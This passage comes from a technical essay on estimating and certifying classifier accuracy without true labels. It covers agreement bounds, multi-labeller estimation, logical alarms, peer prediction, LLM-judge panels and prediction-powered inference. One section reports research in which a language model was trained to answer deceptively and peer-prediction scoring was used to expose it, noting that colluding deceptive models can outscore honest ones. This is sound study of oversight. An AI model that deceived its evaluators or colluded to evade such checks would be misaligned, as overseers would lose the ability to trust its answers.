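| Classifier is right | 0% | 93.75% | 75% |
| Classifier agrees with the majority | 100% | 93.75% | 95% |

The upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy is √0.888, or 94.2%, and the lower bound on the classifier's is 95%. The method would therefore certify the classifier as more accurate than the average annotator, when it is actually three percentage points less accurate.

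The ceiling is valid here because positive dependence holds. An annotator is right on 93% of the items that another annotator gets right, compared with 78% of all items. Only the floor fails. It is 20 points too high because the classifier never gives the true label on items where the majority is wrong.

A larger test set would only increase the statistical confidence in this false result. With 100,000 items in the same proportions, allowances of 0.005 for each bound give a score of 0.99. The error is also hard to detect from the votes, because a typical misleading item has 90% of its votes for the wrong label, and a typical item of the other kind has 95% for the right one.

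In this example the certificate depends on almost perfect copying, because getting even one of the 20 misleading items right would lower the classifier's floor to 94%, just below the ceiling. When annotators are less consistent, a classifier can pass with less perfect copying or much lower accuracy. Suppose there are 30 misleading items, which each annotator gets wrong 60% of the time, and 70 others, which each gets wrong 10% of the time. The average annotator is right on 75% of all items, and the ceiling is 85.4%. A classifier that copies the majority on the 30 misleading items and errs on 14 of the others agrees with the majority on 86%, so it passes with a true accuracy of 56%. The annotators' inconsistency on the misleading items lowers the ceiling, but the majority of a large panel still gets every one of them wrong.

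Real annotators' mistakes do cluster on particular items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the labels that four annotators gave to 500 sentence pairs from a language inference test, counting a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The error rate varied more between pairs than between annotators or labelling rounds. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error, although the researchers identified ambiguity from the labels themselves, which must account for some of that ratio. Because they measured errors against the consensus, their result supports positive dependence but can't show how often the consensus is wrong, or whether classifiers copy its mistakes.

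### Clues in the wording of SNLI

Classifiers trained on SNLI learned its crowdworkers' writing habits along with the task. Each SNLI pair consists of a photo caption and a second sentence that a crowdworker wrote to fit a given label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. It matched 67.0% of the test labels, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

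The clues, which the researchers call annotation artifacts, come from shortcuts the workers took. To contradict a caption, they often used a word such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a purpose. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones or deleted words from the caption. The instructions probably suggested some of these shortcuts. Their worked example used a caption about two dogs running through a field, and the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors." The words "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

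Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into pairs that their caption-blind classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. Three leading models of the time matched 92% to 93% of the labels on the first group but only 69% to 73% on the second. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues. Pairs without a clue may also be harder to judge or more often mislabelled, which could explain some of the drop.

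Other datasets have the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites an earlier finding that classifiers that see only the second sentence do better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), such a classifier did well on SNLI but poorly on sentences that people had written to fool a model.

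As Gururangan and colleagues point out, these clues don't make any particular label wrong. A classifier that labels a pair "contradiction" because it contains "nobody" will usually be right on SNLI. SemBERT's certificate covers only its accuracy on pairs like those in SNLI, and the clues are a good reason not to extend it to language inference in general.

Clues in the wording may also weaken the floor within SNLI. They reveal which label the writer had in mind, and the writer's own label is one of the five votes. If the other four workers split evenly between two labels, the writer's vote decides the majority label. Where the writer was mistaken, a classifier that follows the clue will repeat the mistake and be scored as correct.

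### Do classifiers repeat the majority's mistakes?

A larger crowd can show how often a five-vote majority is unreliable. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 sentence pairs from SNLI's development set. They chose pairs where only three of the five original labels agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of these pairs, or 3.8% of the whole development set. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman wearing headphones and sitting on a bench, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original labels were "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new ones were "neutral".

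Nie and colleagues also scored nine language models against both sets of majority labels, so their results can be used to test the floor's assumption. A model's two scores can differ only because of the pairs whose majority label changed, which made up 25% of the total. RoBERTa-large matched 74.9% of the old labels and 78.7% of the new ones. Dividing the 3.8-point difference by 25% gives 15 points, so on the changed pairs RoBERTa-large gave the new label more often than the old one by 15 percentage points. All nine models favoured the new label, by 5 to 26 points. If the new label is the true one, this is what the floor requires. Unlike the shape detectors, these models had learned from human labels.

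The same calculation gives the opposite result for MultiNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of text. There, the majority label changed on 32% of 1,599 low-agreement pairs. On the pairs that changed, all nine models gave the old label more often than the new one, by 12 to 22 points. If the new labels are right, the floor's assumption failed for every model.

The changed pairs were about 5% of MultiNLI's development set, so a floor calculated on the whole set would have been too high by only roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points. An error of that size would invalidate a certificate only if the classifier had passed by a narrow margin.

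The new labels are an imperfect substitute for true ones. Nie and colleagues had a second crowd of 100 label a sample of the pairs. Its majority matched the first crowd's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, so some of the changed labels could change back. The study also covered only pairs on which the original five workers were divided. The mistakes in the false certificate above were ones nearly everyone makes, so asking more people would not expose them.

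Image classifiers provide more direct evidence of copying. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a program to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among 50,000 images from ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and had five crowdworkers check each one. For 1,428 images, most of the workers rejected the original label and agreed on a different one. The paper ranked 34 classifiers on those images alone. NASNet-large came first with the original, wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The paper suggests that large models have more capacity to learn systematic patterns in the labelling errors, and that developers have favoured designs that score well against the flawed labels.

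However, this comparison favors classifiers that resemble ResNet-50. The flagging program relied on ResNet-50's predictions to select the images, and the corrections that workers could choose were the labels ResNet-50 predicted. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 took two of the top places on these images. A ranking also doesn't show whether any classifier repeated the wrong labels more often than it gave the right ones. On the full set of images, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

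Larger models don't always copy more errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained large language models on labels from smaller ones, and larger students agreed less with their teacher's mistakes. These students had already learned a great deal from other text before training on a fairly small number of the teacher's labels, whereas the ImageNet classifiers had learned directly from a large labelled collection.

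Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't reproduce them without making additional errors elsewhere. A student can easily reproduce mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as reading sarcasm as praise, but has difficulty reproducing random ones. The floor is therefore most trustworthy when the majority's mistakes are random, but the mistakes that remain in a large panel's majority labels are mostly systematic.

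*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns that its encouraging result may not hold for future models. These models will probably be very good at predicting what people will think and say, so a model trained on human labels might reproduce human errors even when it could have given a better answer. The floor's assumption could then become less reliable as models improve.

### Checking the assumptions with true labels

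Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions. The check for the floor compares two counts in a random sample of items: corrections, where the classifier gives the true label and the majority doesn't, and shared mistakes, where both give the same wrong label. The number of corrections minus the number of shared mistakes, divided by the sample size, estimates how far the floor is below the classifier's true accuracy. If the shared mistakes outnumber the corrections, the floor is probably too high.

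In the first false certificate above, a random sample of 100 items would contain about 20 shared mistakes and no corrections, which would expose the problem immediately. The assumption is harder to check when the majority labels are accurate. If the majority is wrong on 4% of items, a sample of 500 items with true labels will include only about 20 that test the assumption, about as many as in the shape experiment.

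The sample of items with true labels has to include some on which the classifier and the majority agree. Labeling only their disagreements would be cheaper but would miss every shared mistake. In the false certificate, they agree on 95 of every 100 items, and both are wrong on 20 of those 95. If someone obtained true labels for 30 agreed items drawn at random from a large test set, the chance of finding no shared mistake would be less than one in a thousand.

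The true labels also have to come from something other than more votes by similar people. In the colour and shape tasks, they came from the recorded counts. SNLI has no comparable source, since the meaning of a sentence depends on how people understand it. The 93 "neutral" votes for the woman with headphones are persuasive mainly because it is easy to see that people can wear headphones without playing music.

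## Estimating accuracy from who disagrees with whom

If three labellers make mistakes independently, we can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree with one another, without any true labels. This estimate is more informative than the agreement bounds, which only limit accuracy from above or below. But it needs a stronger assumption, and shared errors of any kind can make it wrong.

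### Three agreement rates give three accuracies

Take a task with two categories, and suppose that whether one labeller is right about an item has no bearing on whether another is. For a labeller with true accuracy *a*, let *d* = 2*a* − 1. This is the labeller's edge over guessing: 0 for a coin toss, 1 for someone who is always right and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

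agreement rate = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) = (1 + *d*₁*d*₂)/2

Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives the product of two edges. Three labellers form three pairs, which give three products for three unknowns. Multiplying the two products that involve the third labeller and dividing by the product that doesn't leaves that labeller's edge squared:

*d*₃² = (*d*₁*d*₃)(*d*₂*d*₃) / (*d*₁*d*₂)

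Suppose two people agree with each other on 68% of items, and each agrees with a classifier on 77%. The product of their edges is 0.36 for the two people and 0.54 for each person and the classifier. The classifier's squared edge is 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81, so its edge is 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. Each person's edge is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, so each person's accuracy is 80%. The classifier comes out more accurate because each person agrees with it more often than with the other person.

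A square root can also be negative. If the classifier's edge is −0.9, the people's edges are −0.6, and the accuracies become 5%, 20% and 20%. This mirror solution produces exactly the same agreement rates, so ruling it out requires something more, usually the assumption that most labellers do better than chance.

Assuming that annotators beat chance is safe for most tasks as a whole, but the assumption can fail on the items where a certificate matters most. In the earlier film-review example, annotators were right about only 40% of sarcastic reviews, and the classifier that imitated them was right about none. On those reviews, two annotators agree 52% of the time, and each agrees with the classifier 60% of the time. Anyone who assumes that the annotators beat chance would conclude that the annotators are 60% accurate and the classifier is 100% accurate.

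### What shared errors do to the estimates

The next table uses the same two people and classifier, with true accuracies of 80% and 95%, and changes only how often they agree.

| The two people agree on | Each agrees with the classifier on | Estimate for each person | Estimate for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| 80% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| 68% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 68% | 82% | 80% | none (above 100%) |

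In the second row, the two people are both wrong on 10% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, which is enough to reverse the ranking. In the third row, the classifier and each person are both wrong on 2.5% of items instead of 1%, which makes the classifier appear perfect. If they agreed any more often, no possible accuracy would fit the equations, which would be a sign that the labellers share errors.

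These mistakes follow a general pattern, which *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives for this kind of three-way estimate. When two labellers share errors, both look more accurate than they are and the third looks less accurate. A classifier's lead over people can therefore be hidden if the people share errors with one another, and a classifier that shares errors with people can appear to have a lead when it doesn't. The second problem is likely when the classifier was trained on human labels.

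An impossible solution warns that the accuracy estimate is wrong, but the estimate is often far off before the solution becomes impossible. Consider a classifier that is wrong on every item that both people get wrong (4% of the total), on another 4.5% where only the first person is wrong, on 4.5% where only the second is wrong, and on 7% where both are right. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as each person's. It agrees with each person on 77% of items, and they agree with each other on 68%. These are the rates in the first row, so the equations put its accuracy at 95% without producing an impossible solution.

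This method also fails on the earlier example of a false certificate, in which a classifier copied the majority on 20 misleading items out of 100. In that example, two annotators agree 88.8% of the time, and an annotator and the classifier agree 89.5% of the time. From these rates, the method estimates an accuracy of 94.0% for the annotators and 94.8% for the classifier, but the true figures are 78% and 75%.

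Adding a fourth labeller can reveal some shared errors. Four labellers form six pairs, which give six equations in four unknowns, and the product (*d*₁*d*₂)(*d*₃*d*₄) should equal (*d*₁*d*₃)(*d*₂*d*₄). If it doesn't, some of the labellers share errors. But the equations also fit perfectly, however many labellers there are, if every labeller follows the same mistaken belief about what the labels should be and departs from it only at random. The "accuracy" they yield is then how closely each labeller follows that belief.

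### From doctors to spectral methods

In 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated the accuracy of doctors who had assessed patients' files when nobody knew the right answers. Their method allows any number of categories and lets a labeller be better at some than others. It starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority labels, and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for use with language models. The first step treats the current guess as correct and estimates how common each category is and how often each labeller gives each answer to items in that category. The second uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

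Suppose the current accuracy estimates are 80% for each of two people and 95% for a classifier, and the two categories are equally common. Both people label an item "tumour" and the classifier labels it "no tumour". The evidence for "tumour" is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.032, and for "no tumour" it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.038. The probability of "no tumour" is therefore 0.038 / 0.070, or 54%, so the method slightly favours the classifier's label over the one both people chose. In this way, the method can find a labeller who is better than the majority, although it starts from the majority's answers. It can also converge on a poor solution close to its starting point.

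The procedure still produces estimates when there are too few labellers to determine their accuracies. Two labellers have only one agreement rate between them, so the method needs other information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to the labels of two language models. It started the method from 400 human-labelled examples and built in a preference for solutions in which the models are usually right, so its estimates depend partly on both, not only on the models' disagreements.

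An extension called GLAD models each item's difficulty as well as each labeller's ability. The chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the labeller's ability and *β* is how easy the item is. This accounts for one source of shared errors, because everyone does worse on hard items. It doesn't help with misleading items, which able labellers usually get wrong. With two categories, such an item has a negative *β* and produces the same pattern of votes as an easy item with the opposite true label.

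*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two labellers can be enough if they label two populations. Suppose two medical tests are run on the same patients at two clinics, one where a disease is common and one where it is rare. There are six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick patients at each clinic. Each clinic supplies a two-by-two table of results, which contains three independent numbers because its four shares must add up to one, and the six numbers from the two tables determine the six unknowns.

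The same approach could work for a classifier, with an annotator as the second test and two batches of items with different mixes of categories as the two populations. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains that the approach assumes each test has the same error rates in every population and that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition. The first assumption is doubtful if, say, the clinic with more disease also sees more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. The second fails if the tests tend to err on the same patients.

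Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, returned to agreement rates. Their starting point is an identity that holds whether or not errors are independent:

agreement rate = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates, and *e*₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. If the errors are independent, *e*₁₂ equals *e*₁*e*₂, and the identity reduces to the three-labeller equations. Otherwise, there are more unknowns than equations, and the researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. On two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. That is impressive for a method that uses no true labels, but the error is about as large as the lead a certificate typically has to establish.

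Errors can be dependent even when labellers share no mistaken belief. Suppose half the items belong to category A and half to B. Three labellers are always right on A but only 60% of the time on B, where their errors are independent. Each is 80% accurate overall. Any two of them agree on 76% of items, and the three-labeller equations then give an estimated accuracy of 86%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, calls the three-labeller solution of Platanios and colleagues incorrect for this reason. The solution is exact when errors are independent across all items, a much stronger condition than independence within each category.

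Spectral methods need only independence within categories. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, coded the two answers as +1 and −1 and used the covariance between labellers in place of the agreement rate. The covariance is the average product of two labellers' answers minus the product of their average answers, which removes the agreement that arises because both favour the same label. They proved that:

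covariance = (2*π*₁ − 1)(2*π*₂ − 1)(1 − *b*²)

Balanced accuracy, *π*, is the mean of a labeller's accuracy on the two categories, and *b* is the difference between the categories' shares of the items. In the example with categories A and B, *b* is 0 and the covariance is 0.36, which gives the correct answer of 80%.

Every covariance between two different labellers is again a product of two numbers, one for each labeller. A standard matrix calculation finds the numbers that best fit the whole table of covariances, which are the entries of its leading eigenvector. Sorting these numbers ranks the labellers. If the mix of categories is unknown, so is the factor 1 − *b*². The method can then rank a classifier above an annotator in balanced accuracy, but it can't estimate how accurate either one is.

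In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 items, the method ranked the most accurate classifier first at least 80% of the time, even when a third of the classifiers belonged to a "cartel" designed to reproduce a different set of labels. The method ignores the cartel if the cartel's labels are unrelated to the truth and its signal is weaker than that of the true labels. Every method Parisi and colleagues tried fails when the cartel is too large. Annotators who read sarcasm as praise act like a cartel without conspiring, and a classifier trained on their labels becomes part of that cartel. These annotators are harder to tell apart from honest labellers because their labels are right on most reviews.

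The researchers also applied 33 machine-learning methods to 17 real datasets. On some, the errors were close to independent and the covariances had the predicted form. On others, many classifiers made identical errors. Newer methods also try to estimate these dependencies. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes one called CARE, which models the biases and correlations of language-model judges without any labels. But CARE still has the problem of the 80%-accurate classifier above, where two explanations fit the same agreement rates and choosing between them requires an assumption about which errors are likely.

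Corrada-Emmanuel tested how well an impossible solution warns that classifiers' errors are not independent. He derived an exact solution for three classifiers from all eight ways they can vote on an item, assuming independent errors within each category, and tried it on samples of 1,000 items, 400 of them in the first category. For one trio of classifiers on UCI Adult, a benchmark of census records, the solution contained the square root of a negative number, which proves that their errors were not independent. For another trio on the same benchmark, the solution was real but inaccurate, with 211 items in the first category instead of 400 and one classifier's accuracy on that category estimated at 80% when it was 56%.

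### Ruling out scores by logic alone

Another approach makes no assumption about how errors are related. It lists every combination of scores that the observed answers allow, rather than estimating one accuracy for each labeller. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a classifier that labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". Before anyone sees its answers, 286 combinations are possible for how many items truly are "a" and how many of each kind the classifier got right. Seeing the answers reduces these to 35, because between zero and four of its "a" answers can be right, and between zero and six of its "b" answers.

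One labeller's ten answers don't show whether that labeller is good, because all ten could be right. But if two labellers disagree on 32% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their error rates add up to at least 32% and their mean accuracy is at most 84%. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this reasoning to build an alarm. A user sets a standard, such as every labeller being right on more than half the items in each category, and a program checks whether any answer key would let all the labellers meet it. If none would, at least one labeller falls short of the standard.

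*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) demonstrates the alarm on 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark for model judges. For each pair, the judge chooses answer A, answer B, or a tie. GPT-4 chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times. A panel of the benchmark's creators chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times.

Suppose the standard is that both judges are right on more than two thirds of the items in each category. GPT-4 labeled only four items "A", so the answer key can contain at most five As. The panel labeled only ten items "B", so the key can contain at most 14 Bs. GPT-4 labeled only three items ties, so the key can contain at most four ties. These limits add up to 23 items, but the test has 25. The alarm is triggered because no answer key lets both judges meet the standard.

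Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any standard above 46%, but the published counts do not support a figure that low. The answer key below is consistent with those counts, including the ones for how the two judges answered the same items. Under this key, both judges answer at least two thirds of the items in every category correctly.

| | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
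| Items in this answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-4 right on | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Panel right on | 5 | 10 | 4 |

With a 50% standard, the alarm should therefore stay silent, even though a separate set of human experts judged GPT-4 right on only about 14% of the ties. This can happen because the logic allows for the most favourable answer key, which may be far from the real one.

The main attraction of this kind of alarm is that it never goes off falsely if the test has a correct answer key. It can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. It also can't certify that a classifier is more accurate than a person, because the person's own answers are one possible answer key.

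Corrada-Emmanuel suggests a more modest use. Researchers who build a benchmark from the labels of disagreeing experts could report the highest accuracy that those experts could all have reached. The human experts behind MT-Bench agreed about 80% of the time, so two such experts cannot both be more than about 90% accurate.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

The methods so far take the labels as given. Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, instead tries to give labellers a reason to be truthful. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model's answer to a question, the source, receives a score for how much it helps a predictor, usually a small language model, to guess another model's answer, the target:

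score = log Pr(target answer given source answer) − log Pr(target answer)

If the predictor gives the target answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading the source answer, the score is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. If the probability instead falls from 20% to 10%, the score is about −0.69. Every participant serves as both source and target, and a participant's final score is the average of its scores as a source.

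Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by lying if the other participants and the predictors are honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. The proof assumes that participants and predictors share a prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers before seeing any. The researchers concede that this is unrealistic, and also prove an approximate version in which priors differ but come from the same population, provided there are enough participants and predictors.

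In both proofs, "honest" means that a participant reports the answer it actually holds. A participant that mistakes sarcasm for praise is honest when it reports praise. The theorems therefore protect against lying and withholding, but not against error.

The experiments used models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, and 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a model judge with 7 billion parameters.

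Small predictors also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a misleading source harms a weak predictor more because a weak predictor has to rely on the source, while a strong one can work out much of the answer by itself. Depending on the pairing of predictor and participant, the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions.

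The scores are less encouraging as a measure of accuracy. The three Llama models generally scored in order of size, with the largest highest. When the researchers compared average scores with true accuracy subject by subject, the overall correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was at best 0.19, and with the 7-billion-parameter predictor it was −0.16. The paper correctly points out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but this does not explain a negative correlation.

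A ranking by mutual predictability shows whose answers carry the most information about everyone else's. This matches a ranking by accuracy only when the truth is the main thing the answers have in common, as it probably is in mathematics. In the film reviews, the imitator's label matches an average annotator's on 78% of reviews, while a perfect classifier's matches on only 76%, so the imitator predicts annotators' labels better though it is less accurate. Qiu and colleagues reply in part that a better-informed source can help a predictor anticipate where others will go wrong. Their models had room to do that because their answers ran to hundreds of words of reasoning, but a bare label leaves no such room.

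When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller predictor still scored the honest ones higher when two were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. The theorems cover only a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

### When model judges agree with each other

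Developers now often use panels of language models as judges and treat agreement within a panel as a sign of quality. This would be justified if the judges erred independently, but several studies from 2026 suggest that they don't.

In the extreme case, the agreement is between two runs of the same judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but were strongly influenced by the order of the two answers they were comparing. Running such a judge a second time adds almost no evidence.

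Two closely related judges may be little better. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked model judges to find the first mistake in the work of a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks step by step. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of 57 cases. Among judges that were not near-copies, the pair that agreed most often did so in only 21. The researchers then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after each marked step to measure how much the step had lowered its chance of success. For each of the two GPT-6 judges, 30 of the 46 marked steps had not lowered it. Some of those steps may still have been mistakes that the agent could recover from, but the two judges' frequent agreement was not evidence that they had found where the task went wrong.

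*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between a judge and a person. The judges were apparently agreeing about something different from what the people agreed about.

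These figures show how the three-labeller method can fail in practice. If all the raters were measuring the same quality with independent errors, their correlations would multiply as the edges over guessing do. Applied to two judges and one person, the equations give each judge a correlation of 0.60 with the true quality and the person 0.35. Applied to two people and one judge, they give each person 0.60 and the judge 0.35, so whichever group has two members looks better. Using two of each reveals the contradiction, because 0.356 × 0.357 should equal 0.207 × 0.207 but is about three times as large. It doesn't show which group is right.

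The gap was smaller where the answers could be checked. On task quality, which asked whether an answer met verifiable requirements, correlations between judges and people were 88% as high as those between people, compared with 58% for linguistic acceptability. Adding more judges to a panel brought its average closer to what the judges had in common, not to the human ratings. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) likewise found that model judges write sophisticated critiques but often base their scores on the same surface features.

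In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, clearer instructions raised agreement both among people and between people and models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to clarify instructions without human labels. They found the parts of a scoring guide on which five model judges disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting other parts of the guide in the same way had almost no effect, so the procedure had found real ambiguities.

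However, the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Han and Kim point out that disagreement among judges can reveal that a sentence has two readings, but not which one the human annotators had in mind. They suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous parts and a small set of human labels to settle them.

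## How far weaker judges can stretch a small set of true labels

Annotators and model judges may share errors with one another and with the classifier, so their labels alone cannot establish its accuracy. True labels on a random sample can establish it, but they are scarce. If a classifier is right on 95% of items, a sample of 200 gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which may be as large as the classifier's lead over humans. Prediction-powered inference uses an inexpensive judge to get a more precise estimate from such a sample. It does not assume that the judge is accurate or that its errors are independent of the classifier's.

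### Measuring a judge's bias and subtracting it

The judge marks the classifier's answers on a large set of items as right (1) or wrong (0), usually by labelling each item itself and checking whether the classifier gave the same label. On a small random sample, true labels supply true marks as well. Then:

estimated accuracy = average judge mark on the large set + average of (true mark − judge mark) on the sample

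Suppose the judge marks 86% of 10,000 answers as right. On a separate sample of 200, it marks 88% as right, but 96% are right according to the true labels. The judge's figure was eight points too low on the sample, so the estimated accuracy is 86% + 8% = 94%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true accuracy over many random samples, however bad the judge is.

Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. Take a judge who is right on 90% of items and a classifier that is right on 95%, with two categories and independent errors. The 200 true labels alone give a standard error of 1.5 points, but the formula above gives 2.1, so the judge has made the estimate worse. The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

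tuned estimate = average true mark on the sample + *λ* × (average judge mark on the large set − average judge mark on the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original formula, and setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge. The term in brackets estimates how much harder or easier the sample is than the large set. In the example, the judge's marks were two points higher on the sample than on the large set, which suggests the sample was slightly easy. The best weight here is about 0.32, so the tuned estimate is 96% − 0.6% = 95.4%, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the sample.

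The saving in true labels depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. If the large set is much bigger than the sample, the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². The sample then gives the same precision as a sample 1/(1 − *r*²) times as large would give without the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule for planning how many true labels to collect. A judge whose marks explain half the variation in the true marks roughly halves the number needed. In simulations, the rule became noticeably inaccurate only with fewer than 20 true labels.

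Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no marks on random samples. Even unlimited judge marks can therefore multiply the value of the true labels by at most a fixed factor.

### Why the saving stops at half

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns a judge whose marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the classifier's answers. For such a judge, *r*² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. With two categories, a mark is right exactly when the judge's own label is right, so the condition is that the judge is no more accurate than the classifier. With more categories, the judge's marks can be more accurate than its labels, because a judge whose own label is wrong still correctly rejects the classifier's answer when that answer is a different wrong label.

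The limit arises because the judge mismarks at least as many items as the classifier gets wrong. At best, an equally accurate judge flags every real error and raises an equal number of false alarms, so only half of the flagged items are errors. If both are 95% accurate, such a judge stretches the true labels by a factor of 1.9. The factor approaches two only as both approach perfect accuracy.

The next table returns to the 90% judge and the 95% classifier, and varies only where the judge errs.

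| Where the judge errs | Answers the judge marks as right | *r*² | Factor | True labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wherever the classifier does, and on another 5% of items | 95% | 0.003 | 1.003 | 997 |
| Independently of the classifier | 86% | 0.25 | 1.34 | 748 |
| Only where the classifier is right | 85% | 0.30 | 1.43 | 702 |

In the first row, the judge's average mark is exactly correct only because its missed errors and false alarms cancel out. Checking that they do takes about as many true labels as measuring the accuracy directly. Dorner and colleagues proved that in a two-category task, the factor is never above 1.125 when the classifier is right on every item the judge gets right, which is also the condition that reverses rankings.

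The limit also applies to human judges. If a crowd's majority label is less accurate than the classifier, unlimited crowd labels help at most as much as doubling the number of true labels. They may help far less if the classifier learned from similar labels, since it will then tend to make the same errors as the crowd, as in the first row. Shared errors could make the agreement bounds certify the wrong classifier. Here they only remove the benefit of the crowd labels, because the errors can still be detected with the true labels.

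The theorem is about estimating one classifier's accuracy, but a certificate may instead depend on how far the classifier outperforms an annotator who labelled the same items. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) analysed this kind of comparison for translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. The share of human annotations saved is again a squared correlation, here between the true difference in the two systems' scores and the judge's estimate of that difference. The share can be substantial even if the correlation is negative, because a judge who is reliably wrong is still informative.

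Suppose a task has two categories, the classifier's lead over the annotator is small, and the judge's errors favour neither side. The correlation is then about 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy on items where the classifier and the annotator disagree. A judge who is right on 90% of those items gives a factor of about 2.8, which is above the limit for a single accuracy. At 70%, the factor is only 1.2. Disputed items are often hard, so the lower figure is probably more typical.

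### Savings in practice, and ways around the limit

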